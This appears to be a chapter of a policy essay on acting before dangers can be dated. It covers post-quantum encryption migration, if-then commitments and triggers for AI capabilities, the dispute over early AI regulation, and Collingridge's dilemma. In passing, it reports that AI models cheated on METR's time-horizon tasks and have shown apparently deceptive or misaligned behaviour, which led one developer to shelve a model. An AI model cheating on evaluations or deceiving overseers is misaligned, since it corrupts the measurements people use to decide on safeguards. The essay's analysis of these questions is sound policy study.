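Encryption is a current example, because a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's messages, and nobody knows when one will exist. Russ Housley, an internet security engineer quoted by SC Media, argues that this uncertainty is no reason to wait and that software makers should already be signing their updates with algorithms that resist quantum computers. Eavesdroppers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists. If replacing the old encryption takes eight years and messages must stay secret for ten, a machine that arrives at any time in the next 18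 years will expose some of them. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance that one arrives in that time is 60%.

The US standards agency NIST spent eight years producing quantum-resistant encryption standards and tells organisations to start adopting them now. In 2024, the White House budget office estimated that the switch would cost $7.1 billion for federal systems, excluding national security systems. Buying equipment that can accept new algorithms costs much less than replacing everything. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also urged operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to change algorithms.

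Agility also helps against dangers that nobody predicted. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that US, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in early December 2026. They were responding to discoveries about current cryptography that AI developers had privately disclosed, rather than to a quantum computer. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Organisations that had prepared for quantum computers had already done much of the work needed to prepare for this threat.

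An early prototype can be an option too. The AI researcher Donald Michie thought that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century work on mechanical computers came too soon to succeed. Gwern, building on a suggestion by Michie, says that Babbage should have aimed to show that a programmable machine was possible and that slow, bulky mechanical parts were holding it back. Governments could then have looked for a better component. But an option is worthless if nobody uses it. People forgot Babbage's work and later reinvented it, and an office that buys adaptable equipment but never installs the new algorithms is as exposed as before.

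Spreading bets over several routes or firms protects against choosing the wrong one, but it fails when the bets share a weakness. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026), the two main US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography come from the same mathematical family, and the backup for exchanging keys, which uses a different family, is unfinished. Suppose two schemes each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If a flaw in their shared mathematics accounts for eight of the ten percentage points, that chance is about 8%, only slightly lower than the risk of relying on one scheme.

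### Triggers that start a prepared plan

Another way to avoid forecasting a date is to agree now on what to do when a particular event happens. The Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments" for AI, under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must delay the model until certain protections are in place. Its main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People who expect this capability soon can support the commitment because it will bring in protections soon, and people who think it is decades away can support it because it will require little more than the tests until then.

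The trigger has to fire early enough for the protections to be ready. Suppose a capability doubles every 131 days, one of METR's estimates for the length of tasks AI can complete, and the protections take a year to build. The trigger must then fire at about one-seventh of the dangerous level. If the capability actually doubles every 89 days, it will reach the dangerous level in about eight months, four months before the protections are ready. Using a trigger therefore still requires a forecast of speed, but over months instead of decades.

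Test results can also be unclear. METR gave three time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on different ways of treating cheating, and only one would have set off a trigger at 100 hours.

Even a clear signal may not lead to action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and developers have not paused. Nobody made that commitment, and "looks like" is too vague for a good trigger, so the example doesn't prove that companies would break a real promise. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment tests, but delaying one product is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development, especially if rivals carry on. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that voluntary promises will not restrain companies in the long run, and says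 that early ones may include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals are close to overtaking it.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for governments to make such commitments to one another. A critic on the LessWrong page *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* describes this as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. The objection is strongest where one step past the trigger could be fatal and weaker where the damage would build up slowly. For slow harms, though, the Carnegie Endowment thinks responding as problems appear may be better than setting a trigger in advance.

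### The dispute over acting early

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for acting on AI now because they think there is a strong chance that nobody will know when dangerous AI is coming until it is too late for governments to respond. If they are right, insisting on a date first amounts to deciding not to act. The argument is sound for any hazard that gives no clear warning, and the calculations about preparation support it when the possible loss is vast. But it does not show that the danger is real or that a particular policy would reduce it, and acting early also has drawbacks.

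In 2019 OpenAI, where Jack Clark then worked, at first released only part of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Five years later, Clark wrote in *Import AI 375* that all of this had happened, but mostly with much better models, much later and with less effect than expected. The most disruptive use was the mass production of low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

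Clark also suspects that holding GPT-2 back encouraged others to copy it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is one participant's judgement, and nobody can know how many copies would have appeared otherwise. The fall in training costs is firmer evidence that the delay could not have achieved much. Such a model cost roughly $50,000 to train in 2019 and, by Clark's estimate, about $250 in 2024.

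A forecaster who warns early can lose credibility even when they are right about the outcome. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, somebody who warns that it will happen "within five years" has a 77% chance of being wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by refusing to name a date. A government that prepares for the same event has a 60% chance of seeing nothing happen in the first ten years, and voters may conclude that it wasted their money. Clark adds in *Import AI 410* that a policymaker has to take staff away from other urgent problems to work on AI. If the policy succeeds, it prevents a disaster that most people had never heard of, so few will know that it worked.

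Rules can also be written for the wrong form of a technology. Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's AI chief, compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The comparison is partly about timing, but it works better as a point about design, because safety rules written in 1920 would have been about propellers and piston engines. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* replies that one breakthrough could bring dangerous AI within months, so the rules must exist beforehand. Both points can be right if the rules describe what a system can do instead of how it works. For example, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would have missed those models, while a rule about helping novices make weapons would apply to any design.

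Clark, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can reliably predict when these dangers will arrive, but they disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo. Yudkowsky and Soares fear extinction, which nobody could reverse. Clark argues that governments rarely give back powers they have taken, so he prefers a few measures that would be useful in any future, such as having governments measure what AI systems can do. That is a cheap option in the sense used above, but its value depends on getting a warning, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt will come.

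### Steering a technology while it is still unfamiliar

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, explained why such decisions are hard to time. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* says these effects are hard to know early because young technologies are still changing and many of their effects appear only once people use them on a large scale.

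Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling write that long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure make correction hard. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they fail.

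He also warned that preparing for a forecast can make it come true. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build extra power stations just in case. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, and the planners take this as proof that they were right. He called this the "hedging circle".

Critics have found the dilemma too simple. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how to give those people real influence.

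Correcting mistakes works only if people notice them in time and survive them. A city can replace a bad bus system, but nobody can make a message secret again after an enemy has decrypted it, and no one would be left to correct a policy that had allowed human extinction. When the harm would be irreversible, it is safer to act early and make the action easy to undo. For example, a licensing law that expires after five years unless the legislature renews it would partly answer Clark's worry about permanent powers, though it might lapse just before it was needed.
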